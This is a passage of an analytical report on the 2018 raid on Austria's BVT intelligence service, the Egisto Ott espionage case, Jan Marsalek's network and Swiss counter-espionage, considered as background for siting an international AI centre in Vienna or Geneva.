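In August 2018 the Higher Regional Court in Vienna overturned the approval to search B.P.'s office and safe at the BVT but let the search of his home stand. According to the SPÖ, the home search was the only one the court upheld. Schaunig (2025) also writes in *House Searches and Seizures in Criminal Proceedings* that the court found most of the searches unlawful. The OGH dates the ruling to 22 August and the SPÖ to 28 August, which may be when the parties learned of it.

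The court accepted that the dossier and the witnesses gave prosecutors grounds for an initial suspicion against B.P., and its ruling did not clear the suspects. But it held that prosecutors did not need to search his home or office for the passports, and that no urgency justified going to the duty judge.

The different outcomes for home and office make sense given the prosecutors' alternatives. They could hardly ask a suspect to hand over evidence from his own house, but they could ask a public authority to supply files. The SPÖ reports that BVT staff offered to hand over data voluntarily and that the prosecutors could not say what they were looking for. Lawyers have since debated this alternative. Schaunig cites an article by Tipold that, judging by its title, discusses whether a house search or a request for official assistance was the right instrument.

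B.P. also challenged the search of his home, but the OGH rejected his application in October 2020. Its decision describes the investigation of him and others as still open. Prosecutors had dropped the case against Gridling by early November 2018.

### Was the raid a political seizure?

SPÖ members of parliament first asked for an inquiry on 21 March 2018, three weeks after the raid. Parliament later set up a committee, which questioned 88 people in 45 sessions. Its members then published rival reports, so the inquiry produced no account that all parties accepted. The parties came closest to agreeing on whether the search was legal. Even the ÖVP, which had governed with Kickl until May 2019, called the raid illegal in the title of its report, *Von „Dirty Campaigning“ zur illegalen Razzia* (Schwarz, Gödl and colleagues). The NEOS report, published by the Austrian Parliament, has chapters on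 the short phone call that secured the judge's approval and on BVT data in plastic bags.

The SPÖ accuses Kickl of using the dossier to remove officials loyal to the ÖVP and to find out what the service knew about the far right and his own party. Its evidence for the ministry's involvement is strong. Schmudermayer noted that Goldgruber said he had orders from the minister to "clean up" the ministry. Goldgruber first denied this, then said he could not remember it. The ministry chose the police unit and found the witnesses. After the search, the ministry suspended Gridling, although the federal president had just signed the papers for his new term.

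Its evidence for the motive is more circumstantial. On 29 January, a month before the raid, Goldgruber questioned Gridling about the BVT's investigations of far-right groups. Gridling recalled that Goldgruber had even asked for the names of undercover officers, while Goldgruber did not remember asking where the service used them. The day after the search, EGS officers brought Goldgruber documents from it. He said the documents were only lists of what the officers had taken, but the list from the extremism unit also contained the login details for the unit head's phone and electronic files. This is consistent with an attempt to reach the files on the far right but does not prove one. An EGS officer gave a more innocent explanation for part of the search, saying his instructions were to pick out emails that mentioned Wolfgang Zöhrer, one of the suspects.

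Kickl and his party held the prosecutors responsible. Kickl said Goldgruber had told him about the visit to the prosecutors and, on 27 February, about the planned search. Sebastian Kurz, the chancellor at the time, testified that Kickl had assured him everything was lawful. In the Austrian Parliament's *Stellungnahmen zum Ausschussbericht*, a collection of replies to the committee's report, Goldgruber wrote that he had always avoided hearing details of planned investigative steps so that nobody could suspect him of exerting influence. In the Austrian Parliament's *Stellungnahmen zum Fraktionsbericht der JETZT*, he said the media had invented his image as a man sent to clean up.

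Part of this defence holds. A minister cannot approve a house search, and the prosecutors and the judge could have refused. Schmudermayer did refuse when Lett suggested tapping phones, so she was not simply following the ministry's wishes. But Goldgruber attended the planning meeting the day before the raid, which is hard to reconcile with his claim to have kept his distance. At most, the evidence shows that the ministry's leadership pushed the case forward and supplied a commander from the FPÖ, while the prosecutors made the decision to search on weak grounds and in needless haste.

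Some critics think the service was already failing before the raid. The SPÖ devotes much of its report to what it calls a "black network", after the ÖVP's party colour, and accuses a series of ÖVP interior ministers of filling the BVT and the ministry with loyalists since 2000. JETZT, a small opposition party, also wrote about failings inside the service. The later conviction of Egisto Ott, who had worked there, supports this view. The raid could still have been political, since an unfriendly minister can find plenty of reasons to act against a badly run service.

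### Who wrote the dossier?

Nobody has proved who wrote the document. The SPÖ attributes it to one or more insiders, which is plausible given what the author or authors knew. Schmudermayer spent the first months of her investigation trying to identify them, and issued several orders to secure data that might help. In October 2020 the OGH still called the document an anonymous complaint.

More is known about how the dossier circulated. Goldgruber got his copy from Lansky, the lawyer whose data B.P. had allegedly copied, and Lansky also arranged the appointment with the prosecutors. Lansky had an obvious interest in an investigation, but passing on the dossier doesn't show that he wrote it. One of the witnesses, a former BVT department head, had been in touch with two of the others before they testified. The SPÖ suspects that he was recruiting people to support the dossier's claims.

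Some also suspect that Jan Marsalek, the fugitive former executive of the payments company Wirecard, who allegedly ran sources inside the BVT for Russia, helped bring about the raid. Russia gained when Western services stopped trusting Vienna, but Marsalek plays no part in the SPÖ's reconstruction of how the dossier reached the prosecutors. Evidence of his involvement would have to connect him to the dossier's author, to Lansky, to the witnesses or to the ministry's decisions in early 2018, and not just to BVT officers in other matters.

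### How intelligence services share secrets

*Liaison*, the exchange of information between different states' intelligence services, works mostly on trust. Under its most important convention, the *third-party rule*, a service may not pass on information without the consent of the service that supplied it. Suppose the Dutch service tells the BVT that a Russian officer will meet a source in Vienna. The BVT can watch the meeting, but it has to ask the Dutch before it tells the Hungarian service, puts the tip in a court file or briefs a minister's political adviser. The Dutch may refuse, for instance because only one person could have told them about the meeting and sharing the tip could expose that person.

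The raid clearly broke this rule, because police officers and prosecutors obtained partner data from the BVT without the consent of any of the services that had supplied it.

Sharing is also voluntary, and belonging to a forum like the Club de Berne doesn't entitle a state to any particular report. A partner that loses confidence in a service can leave it off the next message without announcing a decision or giving a reason, and the excluded service may never notice. This makes a loss of trust hard to measure even for insiders, and harder for journalists.

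Such a loss hurts a small service more than a large one. B.P. told the inquiry that the BVT relied primarily on outside information, which it received through personal relationships built up over years, and that the trust in those relationships was now dead.

### What the partners did

After the raid, Austria withdrew from some European intelligence meetings, the Club considered suspending the BVT but did not do so, and individual services withheld information from Austria. The press often treated these three developments as one.

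The withdrawal was Austria's own decision. Gridling's deputy, Dominik Fasching, who ran the BVT while Gridling was suspended, pulled it out of the Club's working groups to build confidence. Gridling kept it out after his return, and it was still out in June 2019. According to the SPÖ, Gridling told the inquiry in February 2019 that the BVT had only just avoided being thrown out of the Club.

On 26 June 2018 the BVT's head of legal affairs warned the prosecutors in writing that the Club might suspend Austria, but it never did. In testimony published by the Austrian Parliament, Gridling said that Austria was still a member of the Club and that this had not changed, although partners were asking critical questions.

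Withheld information is the hardest of the three to document, and the best evidence for it is two leaked documents. The newspaper Heute published one in August 2018, according to which the Italian authorities had blocked cooperation with the BVT as early as March. In November the weekly Falter printed the other, a message from Finland's security service to the Club's members marked "except BVT Vienna". The Finnish service did not want the BVT to receive information about counterintelligence. The message shows only that one service left the BVT out of one exchange, though the SPÖ treats it as proof that partners had cut Austria off. But counterintelligence is the field in which a partner with suspected Russian connections is most dangerous, and the one that would matter most to an AI centre.

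Germany's position is less clear. Its government reviewed cooperation in March 2018 because the police might have taken German data. By the end of that year the German interior ministry was saying that the domestic service, the BfV, considered the matter closed and would continue to work with the BVT. Yet in May 2019 Die Welt reported that the head of the BfV had again expressed distrust of the Austrians, and that Austria no longer received the material that the Club's Counter Terrorism Group circulated to its members. Both accounts may be true, since a service can continue routine cooperation while withholding its most sensitive material. Kontrast.at, a magazine run by the SPÖ, also reported that a former head of Germany's foreign intelligence service had confirmed limits on cooperation.

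The evidence that British and Dutch services sharply restricted what they shared with the BVT consists of press reports from April 2019. The Washington Post and the New York Times quoted unnamed European intelligence officials who said much the same.

The raid was only one reason partner services became more careful. The FPÖ had signed a cooperation agreement with Vladimir Putin's party, United Russia. From December 2017, the FPÖ also controlled the interior, defence and foreign ministries, which all receive intelligence from abroad. Some partners would probably have become more careful even without the raid. In May 2018, the Austrian who had to cancel a trip to a specialist meeting two hours before leaving for the airport could not have known which reason was decisive.

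### The Club's audit

On 13 February 2019 a team from the Club de Berne inspected the BVT's headquarters to see whether the service could keep its partners' secrets. MI5, the British domestic service, led the team and examined the building. Swiss and German officers checked staff vetting, and Lithuanian specialists examined the computers. The Austrian Parliament's *Veröffentlichung des wörtlichen Protokolls über die öffentliche Befragung der Auskunftsperson* (2019) dates one of Gridling's hearings before the inquiry to the same day.

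The newspaper Österreich obtained the secret report and published it in November 2019. Wolfgang Peschorn, by then the interior minister, confirmed that it was genuine. Its 156 numbered points include observations, recommendations, advice and expectations, so 156 is not a count of security failures.

The most serious finding concerned the BVT's only internal computer network, which nobody had approved for classified information and which was connected to the public internet. Employees could log in from outside with only a password, and the BVT had inadequate means of detecting intruders.

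The auditors worried about the Club's own information as well as Austria's. The BVT received Club material on a separate Neptune terminal, which was approved for information up to the level "secret" and had no connection to other networks. But staff, following the prescribed procedure, used USB sticks to transfer files from the terminal to the internal network, which a hacker might reach from the internet. The auditors told the BVT to cut that network's internet connections and, until then, to circulate partners' sensitive documents only on paper.

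Other weaknesses were more ordinary. Staff could take mobile phones into rooms where they handled secret documents. Anyone could open the upper windows and the fire doors without setting off an alarm. Two people monitored about 100 security cameras on two screens. One of the four antivirus programs came from the Russian company Kaspersky. The service rechecked employees' security clearances every three years but had never withdrawn one as a result. Employees did not have to report trips to countries with aggressive intelligence services. The auditors listed political infiltration by an insider among the main dangers.

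The audit may understate the service's problems. The BVT kept the team out of the areas where its operational investigators worked, saying that nobody handled Club information there, and refused to hand over some documents. The team also visited a year after the raid, so its report cannot show how much damage the raid had done. But the raid would not have connected a network to the internet or ended strict vetting. Such faults probably went back years, which supports those who say that the service was already failing.

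A reply in the Austrian Parliament's *Stellungnahmen zum Fraktionsbericht der ÖVP* makes a similar argument. It disputes that the search caused the damage and refers to a report by partner organisations that Gridling had received, probably the audit. The argument goes too far, because partners may have had two good reasons for distrust. The audit explains why they would hesitate to store secrets at the BVT, and the raid showed them that those secrets could be carried out of the building in a plastic bag.

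### Did Austria miss a warning about the Christchurch attacker?

On 15 March 2019 an Australian gunman murdered worshippers at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. He had exchanged emails with Martin Sellner, a leader of the far-right Identitarian movement in Austria, and had donated 1,500 euros. These links led to the claim that Austria missed information about the gunman because its partners had stopped sharing intelligence with it.

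That would be true only if a partner knew something about the attacker that mattered to Austria and withheld it because of the restrictions. There is no public evidence that any service did. The SPÖ, which had good reason to use such a failure against Kickl, mentions the emails and the donation but does not list a missed warning among the raid's consequences.

The circumstances also make it unlikely. The emails date from early 2018, around the time of the raid and before most of the restrictions began. One of the correspondents was in Austria, so the BVT could have found the emails without foreign help. Neither Australia nor New Zealand belongs to the Club de Berne, so Austria's absence from the working groups would not have affected what those two countries sent. Britain works closely with both countries and could have passed on their intelligence, and it did restrict sharing. But no one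 has shown that Britain had anything to pass on before the attack.

One documented loss in the same field was the May 2018 meeting on the Identitarian movement that the BVT employee could not attend. The isolation therefore deprived Austria of some expertise on the group to which the attacker gave money, but it would be a guess to say that the meeting would have led anyone to him.

### From the BVT to the DSN

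After the audit leaked, the government promised to meet all of the Club's demands and make the BVT a reliable partner again. Before it had finished, a supporter of Islamic State killed four people in Vienna in November 2020. Slovakia had warned Austria months earlier about the man's attempt to buy ammunition, but Austrian authorities, including the BVT, failed to make proper use of the warning. Karl Nehammer, by then interior minister, acknowledged the warning and admitted that something had gone wrong in handling it.

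Ten days after the attack, the government announced that it would separate the BVT's police work from its intelligence work, partly to keep information from foreign partners out of criminal cases. Because the BVT had done both jobs, a tip from abroad could be in the same file as trial evidence, where lawyers and judges might see the tip. The DSN replaced the BVT in December 2021, with separate branches for the two tasks.

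Austria's Code of Criminal Procedure also now has a section on protecting classified information during searches, 112a, and Schaunig cites legal commentary on it from 2023. The section addresses the risk, exposed by the 2018 raid, that police with a warrant could seize a partner service's secrets along with other material.

Some partners shared urgent information with the new service. In August 2024 Austrian police arrested young men who were planning to attack Taylor Swift's concerts in Vienna, and the deputy director of the CIA later said that American intelligence had made the arrests possible. This is weak evidence of general trust, because most services would warn even a partner they disliked about an imminent massacre. Sharing the identity of a Russian agent inside an Austrian ministry would require more trust.

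Outsiders know even less about 2025 and 2026, since neither the Club de Berne nor its members publish what they send to the DSN. By Gridling's account, Austria withdrew from the Club's working groups but never lost its membership, so the claim that it is "still excluded" wrongly assumes that it was excluded in the first place. Several partners also restricted what they sent to the BVT, which no longer exists. Some may still withhold information from its successor, the DSN, but individual governments would decide that, and Austria could be a full member of the Club without knowing about it.

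## What did Egisto Ott do, and what has the court found?

On 20 May 2026 a jury in Vienna found Egisto Ott, a former chief inspector of the BVT, guilty of spying for Russia, and the court sentenced him to four years and one month in prison. Ott denies the charges and has appealed, so the conviction is not final. The case matters for an AI centre in Vienna because a service like the BVT would have to protect it. An officer with Ott's access could find out where the centre's engineers live, what cars they drive and when they travel.

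News articles about Ott often mix what the jury found with what prosecutors allege and what reporters have concluded from leaked messages. This causes the most confusion about two other men: Jan Marsalek, the fugitive Wirecard executive who allegedly gave Ott his orders, and Martin Weiss, Ott's former superior at the BVT. Both are abroad, and neither has stood trial over the spying.

### Nine years from the first warning to the verdict

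Foreign intelligence services, probably including the CIA and Britain's MI6, raised concerns about Ott as early as 2017, according to The Insider's *Jury finds former Austrian intelligence officer Egisto Ott guilty of espionage*. He had repeatedly forwarded data from his official email address to a private account, and the services suspected him of working for Russia. The Austrian authorities suspended him, but The Insider writes that his network of contacts carried on.

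The Insider isn't a neutral source, because its lead investigator, Christo Grozev, was one of the people Ott looked up. But the date it gives fits the report in trend's *Amtsmissbrauch und Spionage* that investigators had been working on the case for nine years when the jury gave its verdict.

Police arrested Ott in March 2024, after The Insider and the German magazine Der Spiegel reported that he had worked for Marsalek. He later left custody while the investigation continued. His trial opened in late January 2026 and lasted twelve days, with about 40 witnesses, according to Brussels Signal's *Former Austrian intelligence officer convicted of spying for Russia* (2026). The eight jurors deliberated for more than eight hours.

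Not every event in the case has the same standing:

| Date | Event | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | Ott starts to work on Marsalek's orders | Indictment |
| 2017 | Foreign services warn Austria about Ott | Press report |
| Summer 2017 | Ott sends a journalist the dossier on the BVT | Charge of July 2026 |
| November 2017 | Russian intelligence obtains an encrypted laptop from Ott | Verdict, under appeal |
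| December 2018 | Ott gives a former member of parliament details about a BVT informant | Charge of May 2026 |
| September 2019 | Ott analyses a murder in Berlin for Russian intelligence | Verdict, under appeal |
| 2021 | Ott looks up Grozev's address | Ott admits the search but disputes its purpose |

If the verdict stands, Ott was still working for Russia about two years after the first foreign warnings.

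### Searches for people Russia wanted to find

The jury found that Ott ran searches on people of interest to the FSB, Russia's domestic security service, and passed on the results. He had no official order for the searches, and the FSB's side paid him for some of them. According to trend, he received fingerprint traces, residence data and credit card data to work from. Prosecutors said he used national and international police databases to obtain people's whereabouts, car registrations and travel movements.

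Such a search is easy for someone with a login. Suppose the FSB knows a defector's name and an old address but has lost track of him. An officer in Vienna types in the name, and the database returns a car registration. He has not broken into anything, and his search looks like thousands of others unless somebody asks which case it was for.

One target was Dmitry Senin, a former Russian intelligence agent who has since claimed asylum in Montenegro. *Austrian former domestic intelligence officer spied for Russia, court finds* (Murphy, 2026, Reuters) reported that Ott acknowledged saving the results of his searches in a private Gmail account or in unrelated BVT case files. Ott said a superior had given him the task, which he called "Operation Doktor", because an allied Western service hoped to recruit Senin.

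The jurors did not believe Ott's story. It could have been true, since intelligence services do make secret requests of this kind and put little on paper. But an officer on a genuine operation would have little reason to keep the results in a Gmail account, where his own service could not protect them.

Grozev, a Bulgarian journalist who then lived in Vienna, had investigated the poisonings of the Russian double agent Sergei Skripal and the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. Ott asked the registration office for Grozev's address in 2021, and burglars broke into the flat in June 2022, according to Kurier's *4 Jahre Haft für Egisto Ott*. Ott said he had asked as a private person, to contact Grozev. Prosecutors said he gave the address to Marsalek, who arranged the break-in. The jury found Ott guilty on this point too. Grozev has left Austria for his safety.

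The Insider writes that Ott took part in the surveillance of Grozev and of its editor-in-chief, Roman Dobrokhotov. In its reading, Marsalek's messages suggest a plan to kidnap or murder the two men. The jury convicted Ott of offences involving information, equipment and money, not an attempt on anyone's life.

### The phones, the laptop and the Berlin murder

In 2017 the staff of Wolfgang Sobotka, then interior minister, went on a boat trip at Tulln, a town on the Danube, and three senior officials' work phones fell into the water. The officials took the phones to the BVT to have the data recovered, according to Tiroler Tageszeitung's *Vier Jahre Haft für Egisto Ott wegen Amtsmissbrauchs und Spionage*. The BVT told them it could not do so, but someone there did extract data, and the phones ended up with Ott.

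The court found that the phones went from Ott through Marsalek to the FSB, and the jurors unanimously classed this as espionage. Ott said he had found the phones in an envelope in his letterbox and given them to nobody. He said he had smashed them with a hammer at his house in Carinthia and dissolved the memory chips in hydrochloric acid. His co-defendant, Anton H., a police officer who worked in computer forensics at the BVT, said the phones had disappeared during a raid. Both stories could be true only if a third person took the phones and posted them to Ott. Anton H. received a suspended sentence of 15 months for abuse of office and breach of secrecy, and this ruling was also not final.

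The laptop was a SINA model, which contains hardware that EU governments use for secure communication. It also held sensitive intelligence from an EU state, so Russian intelligence could hope to learn from both the machine and its files. The jury found that Ott let Russian intelligence have it in November 2017, allegedly for €20,000. Some articles mention several laptops, but the detailed accounts of the verdict describe one.

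The jury treated the handover as espionage to the detriment of Austria, the offence in section 256. If the intelligence came from another state, the verdict suggests that jurors may find harm to Austria even when some of the secrets belong to someone else. But the verdict is a weak precedent for the theft of a UN body's files, because the laptop itself was Austrian government equipment.

Another count concerned the murder of Zelimkhan Khangoshvili, a Chechen exile whom the Russian agent Vadim Krasikov shot in a Berlin park in August 2019. The jury found that, a month later, Ott wrote an analysis for Russian intelligence of the mistakes made in the killing, with proposals for future killings. According to the prosecution, he also covered the German authorities' response. A German court sentenced Krasikov to life in prison, and he returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in August 2024.

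For this job, Ott mainly needed a police officer's knowledge of how investigators work, which an officer keeps even if a suspension takes away his login.

### The sentence, the appeals and the new charges

The court set Ott's sentence at four years and five months, out of a maximum of five years, then reduced it to four years and one month because the proceedings had lasted too long. It also ruled that he must spend 20 months in prison before he can be considered for house arrest with an ankle monitor. The judges confiscated €56,000, which they regarded as the least he had earned from his crimes. The indictment had alleged that he was paid more than €80,000.

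The jury acquitted Ott of aggravated fraud, several minor offences and one of the bribery allegations. Brussels Signal lists aggravated fraud among the convictions, but trend and Kurier report an acquittal. The error may come from the separate conviction for embezzling the laptop.

Ott's lawyer, Anna Mair, said she could not understand how a man with no previous convictions had received almost the maximum sentence. Ott called himself the victim of an intrigue and said people portrayed him as a Russian spy because he had exposed serious abuses and the misuse of millions at the BVT and the interior ministry. The Club de Berne's auditors did find serious failings at the BVT, but those failings don't explain why Ott sent himself the results of searches on a Russian defector.

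Mair filed a plea of nullity, which alleges legal errors in the trial, and appealed against the sentence. Prosecutors also appealed against the length of the sentence, presumably to get a longer one. The conviction was still not final in mid-July, according to News.at's *Weitere Anklage gegen Egisto Ott* (2026), and no higher court appears to have ruled since. Ott may travel freely in the meantime, as Krone's *Warum Egisto Ott noch weiter Reisefreiheit hat* explained after the verdict.

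Prosecutors have brought two further charges. On 22 May they accused Ott of giving a former FPÖ member of parliament confidential information in December 2018 about an occasional BVT informant. The material concerned ATIB, the Austrian offshoot of Turkey's religious authority. On 13 July they charged Ott and Weiss with breaching official secrecy over the dossier that preceded the 2018 raid. Prosecutors say Weiss supplied information and Ott posted the 26-page dossier to a journalist.

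The July charge carries up to three years in prison. Lindorfer (2026) notes in *Causa BVT* that Ott has always denied being behind the dossier, and that the criminal cases against the officials accused in it all ended in acquittal or without a trial. News.at expected the court to hear both new charges together in the autumn, probably without Weiss.

A conviction would settle how the dossier reached that journalist, but it would not show that Russia ordered it. Thalhammer (2026), in *Exklusiv*, draws on the investigation file and treats Russian interests as one possible motive.

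### Marsalek's people in Austria

Marsalek, an Austrian, was chief operating officer of the German payments company Wirecard, which collapsed in 2020 after investigators found €1.9 billion missing from its accounts. He escaped through the airfield at Bad Vöslau, south of Vienna, and probably lives in Russia.

Babel's *The head of a German corporation Jan Marsalek planned to take control* reports that a friend introduced Marsalek to Stanislav Petlinsky in July 2014, at a birthday party on a yacht off Nice. Petlinsky called himself a security adviser, but Austrian investigators believe he was working for the FSB and for Russia's military intelligence service, the GRU. Marsalek then began to travel to Russia much more often.

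According to the court in the Ott case, Marsalek was the link between Vienna and the FSB. Murphy reports that in 2025 a London court also convicted three Bulgarians of belonging to a Russian spy ring that Marsalek ran. He exchanged a great many messages with Orlin Roussev, the ring's leader in Britain.

Press investigations connect Marsalek with several other parts of the Austrian state. Vindobona's *From Wirecard Executive to Russian Power Broker*, which summarises reporting by Der Standard and others, says that he obtained confidential reports on the nerve agent Novichok through the foreign ministry. He also sought defence ministry money for projects in Libya that involved Russian Wagner mercenaries. From 2022 he and Roussev allegedly planned a campaign in Vienna in which people hired for small sums stuck neo-Nazi symbols and references to Ukraine's Azov unit near newspaper offices, so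 that journalists would associate Ukraine with the far right. Marsalek had left Austria about two years earlier, so he could evidently arrange operations in Vienna from abroad.

Much of this reporting rests on Marsalek's own messages, which British police seized when they arrested Roussev's group in early 2023. Austrian authorities hold some of them. Marsalek boasted, so his claims about his own influence deserve much less trust than his requests for information. In October 2021 he wrote to Roussev that they had brought down Sebastian Kurz, the Austrian chancellor who had just resigned. The Austria Press Agency noted that there was no independent evidence for this, and Ed Arnold of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, suggested that Marsalek may have exaggerated to impress people in intelligence circles. By contrast, a message asking for someone's address is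 good evidence that he wanted it, especially if an officer in Vienna searched for that address soon afterwards.

Weiss, the other important figure, headed a department at the BVT and was Ott's direct superior when the foreign warnings arrived. Thalhammer describes him as the most important of the four main witnesses in the investigation that led to the raid, and later as Marsalek's right-hand man. Vindobona calls Weiss and Ott the centre of an intelligence cell inside the BVT that made inquiries and watched people for Russia. Weiss lives in Dubai, where Austrian prosecutors cannot reach him, and no court has tested these claims.

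### How Ott got what he needed

Ott was a chief inspector and did not run the service. Much of what the jury found he did required only the access his job gave him and the help of people who trusted him or owed him a favour. The computer specialist extracted the data from the phones. Prosecutors also alleged that Ott asked partner services in Italy and Britain for assistance.

Those requests exploit the trust between friendly services. An Italian officer who receives an inquiry from a colleague in Vienna can see that it comes from a friendly service, but he usually cannot check whether there is a real case behind it. If he answers, he may unknowingly be working for Russia. A single corrupt officer in a small service can therefore obtain information from well beyond his own country's files. This gave the BVT's partners a reason for caution unrelated to the raid.

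Ott could still have made some inquiries without official access. Austrian registration offices give out addresses to members of the public who can identify the person they are looking for, so the request about Grozev may not have required police privileges.

The response was slow for several reasons. Ott's superior, Weiss, was best placed to notice his private emails and unexplained searches, but if the allegations against Weiss are true, he was working for the same side. Investigators also had to look into people from their own ministry. In a speech published by the Austrian Parliament, a member of the subcommittee for internal affairs said the DSN had rightly not investigated the Ott case, because it concerned a possible cell inside the security service. The member added that years of Austrian investigations had produced no result and that the momentum came from London.

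The dates support the speaker's account, though an opponent of the interior minister might have given it anyway. Austrian investigators had pursued Ott since about 2017, British police seized the messages in 2023, and the arrest followed in 2024. The Insider says its own reporting triggered the arrest. Both accounts attribute the arrest to outsiders, and they are compatible if the reporters drew on some of the same messages.

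Murphy calls Ott's case Austria's biggest espionage case since 2020, when a court convicted a retired army colonel of having spied for Moscow for decades. The colonel served outside the BVT and apparently went undetected for far longer than Ott, so the BVT's chaos and the politics around the raid do not fully explain the slow detection.

An officer like Ott would be more dangerous to an AI centre's staff than to its model weights, which he would probably never have access to. If the security service vets the centre's employees, its files may record their debts, relatives abroad and past affairs. A foreign service that bought those files would know which systems administrator to approach and how. It could also learn whether anyone in Vienna already suspected that administrator.

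### Could it happen today?

The reform that turned the BVT into the DSN is the best reason to think that a case like Ott's could not happen today. In explanatory notes published by the Austrian Federal Chancellery, the government promises transparent hiring, better training, stronger information and personnel security, and more parliamentary oversight. Several of these measures address weaknesses that helped Ott. If the DSN has cut its internal network off from the internet and vets people strictly, an officer would find it harder to send secret material to a Gmail account.

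But the reform does not rule out another such case. The indictment covers the years up to 2022, and the DSN began work in December 2021, so the alleged spying continued after the DSN replaced the BVT. Ott was recruited before the DSN existed, but setting up the new service did not expose him. He was arrested more than two years after it began work, when British police had already held Marsalek's messages for about a year.

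The reform also covers only some of the institutions relevant to Ott's case. Ordinary police officers can search databases too, registration offices are outside the DSN, and the colonel came from the army. The BVT also had vetting rules, but they did not stop Ott, and new hiring rules cannot be used to predict what an officer will do if he is short of money ten years later.

Even if no spies had been found at the DSN, that would be weak evidence that it has none, because the service is still young and the colonel spied for decades before a court convicted him.

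Nico Marchetti, general secretary of the ÖVP, instead said the verdict showed that Austria consistently pursues the networks of foreign powers. The conviction does show that an Austrian jury will find an officer of the country's own service guilty and that judges will impose a sentence close to the maximum. But the court had to shorten the sentence because the case had taken so long, which makes "consistently" harder to accept.

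An officer who did today what Ott did would probably face a higher risk of being caught than he did. How much higher depends mainly on whether someone outside the officer's chain of command regularly compares database searches with open cases and asks about any search that doesn't match a case.

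## Is Geneva better protected than Vienna?

Geneva is probably somewhat better protected than Vienna, although it seems to have at least as many spies. Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service (FIS, or NDB in German) has not collapsed publicly as Austria's BVT did after the 2018 raid, and the Swiss authorities stop many suspected intelligence officers before they arrive. But Swiss criminal law has much the same gap as Austrian law, and two affairs, involving a Russian software company and a Swiss maker of cipher machines, have damaged Switzerland's reputation as a safe place for secrets.

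### How the FIS rates the threat

Switzerland's Federal Intelligence Service publishes an assessment of the country's security every year. *Switzerland's Security 2023* called the threat from foreign espionage high and counted Switzerland among the European states with the most Russian officers under diplomatic cover, partly because it hosts international organisations. *Switzerland's Security 2025* again called the threat high and named Russia and China as the main threats. *Sicherheit Schweiz 2026*, published on 25 June 2026, called the espionage threat "very high".

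The FIS says that most of the conditions that favour espionage have not changed. It attributes the greater threat to harsher covert conflict in Europe and growing tension between the powers. The FIS also wants parliament to give it more authority, and its director, Serge Bavaud, argues for this in the foreword. The new rating may well be right, but outsiders cannot check it.

According to the report by the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), most Russian intelligence staff in the country belong to the SVR, Russia's foreign intelligence service, and both the SVR and the military service GRU run networks of agents there. Much of their work targets other foreigners. In Geneva they try to get information from employees of international organisations and of other states' missions, and officers posing as diplomats attend UN meetings partly to look for people to recruit. The FIS expects Russia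 to keep recruiting online as well, but doubts that this will replace officers on the ground, because agents trust a handler they have met more than one who won't show his face.

An AI centre in Geneva would give these officers more opportunities. If it held a workshop on testing models for biological risks, each member state would choose its own delegates and could include an intelligence officer. That officer could learn in casual conversation who maintains the servers and which staff are unhappy with their contracts.

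### How many officers are there?

Before the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, a government report cited well-founded suspicions that more than a quarter of one state's diplomatic staff were spies, and two newspapers identified the state as Russia, according to Swissinfo. By June 2023 the estimate had risen to roughly a third of 220 accredited Russians, according to the International Business Times' *Switzerland Swarming With Russian Spies*. In 2024 the foreign ministry counted 218 Russian diplomats, and the FIS estimated that at least a third of them worked for the intelligence services, according to Swissinfo's *Russia poses the biggest espionage threat in Switzerland*. Swiss press reports have also put the number of Russian intelligence officers at about 80, said to be a fifth of all those in Europe.

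| Date | Estimate | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2022 | More than a quarter of one state's diplomatic staff | Government report; newspapers named Russia |
| 2023 | About a third of 220 accredited Russians | FIS annual report |
| 2024 | At least a third of 218 | FIS share, foreign ministry count |
| Press figure | About 80 officers | Unnamed or confidential sources |
| 2026 | Dozens of officers for each of a few states | FIS annual report |

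These five figures are not all independent. A third of 218 is about 73, so "at least a third" and "about 80" are probably two versions of the same estimate. The claim about a fifth of Europe's total is weaker still, because the total it implies, about 400 officers, depends on guesses by many other services.

Counterintelligence services rarely explain how they reach such numbers. They usually start with the list of accredited staff and compare it with what they and their partners know. If Moscow proposes someone for Geneva whom Belgium has already expelled as a spy, he is easy to identify. Others stand out because they have held posts that their service traditionally uses as cover, or do little of the work their job title suggests. A defector may also name some.

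The result is a count of suspects and, like the estimate for Vienna, can be too high or too low. A young officer on a first posting, for instance, has no record that anyone could recognise. The share also depends on whether the total includes drivers, technicians and clerks, and press reports use "diplomats" and "accredited staff" interchangeably. The count excludes officers who fly in for a meeting and leave the next day, though NDB says that such visitors come in addition to the resident staff.

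The best comparable figure for Vienna comes from Agentstvo, which linked at least 20 of 117 listed Russian employees, or about 17 percent, to the intelligence services. This does not show that Switzerland has twice Austria's share, because journalists with a database will miss people whom a security service can identify. The Swiss figure also includes the embassy in Bern, not just the missions in Geneva.

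### Why China's officers are harder to count

Russia relies mainly on its embassies and missions for espionage. China's intelligence posts at its diplomatic missions are probably smaller, according to the Swiss Federal Intelligence Service (FIS), and China makes more use of officers who travel under other identities. In 2023 the FIS described them as posing as scientists, journalists and entrepreneurs, according to the International Business Times.

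A Russian officer with diplomatic accreditation is on a list that the host state can check, but he is immune from prosecution if the police catch him. A Chinese officer who poses as a visiting researcher is not on that list, but a court can send him to prison because he has no immunity. Immigration checks and careful employers matter more against him than expulsions and limits on embassy staff, which do little.

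Those checks rarely stop anyone. In 2025 the FIS recommended refusing only five applications for jobs and residence permits, across all nationalities and all kinds of security risk. The number may be low because few spies apply, or because the service can recognise few of those who do.

NDB also points out that Chinese law obliges citizens and organisations to cooperate with the authorities, including the intelligence services. A Chinese engineer at an international centre may therefore find it hard to refuse to cooperate if an officer approaches her family in China, though the law does not in itself make her a spy.

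Demand for AI secrets may also grow. The FIS includes AI among the technologies that states increasingly treat as strategic. It warns that if the United States raises further barriers to technology exports to China, espionage will remain a way to obtain the technology, including in Switzerland.

### What Swiss law punishes

Four articles of the Swiss Criminal Code deal with espionage:

- Article 272 covers political intelligence for a foreign state, party or other organisation, to the detriment of Switzerland or its nationals, residents or organisations.
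- Article 273 covers people who obtain a manufacturing or trade secret for a foreign authority, organisation or company, or who pass one on.
- Article 274 covers military intelligence for a foreign state to the detriment of Switzerland.
- Article 301 covers military intelligence that someone on Swiss territory conducts for one foreign state against another.

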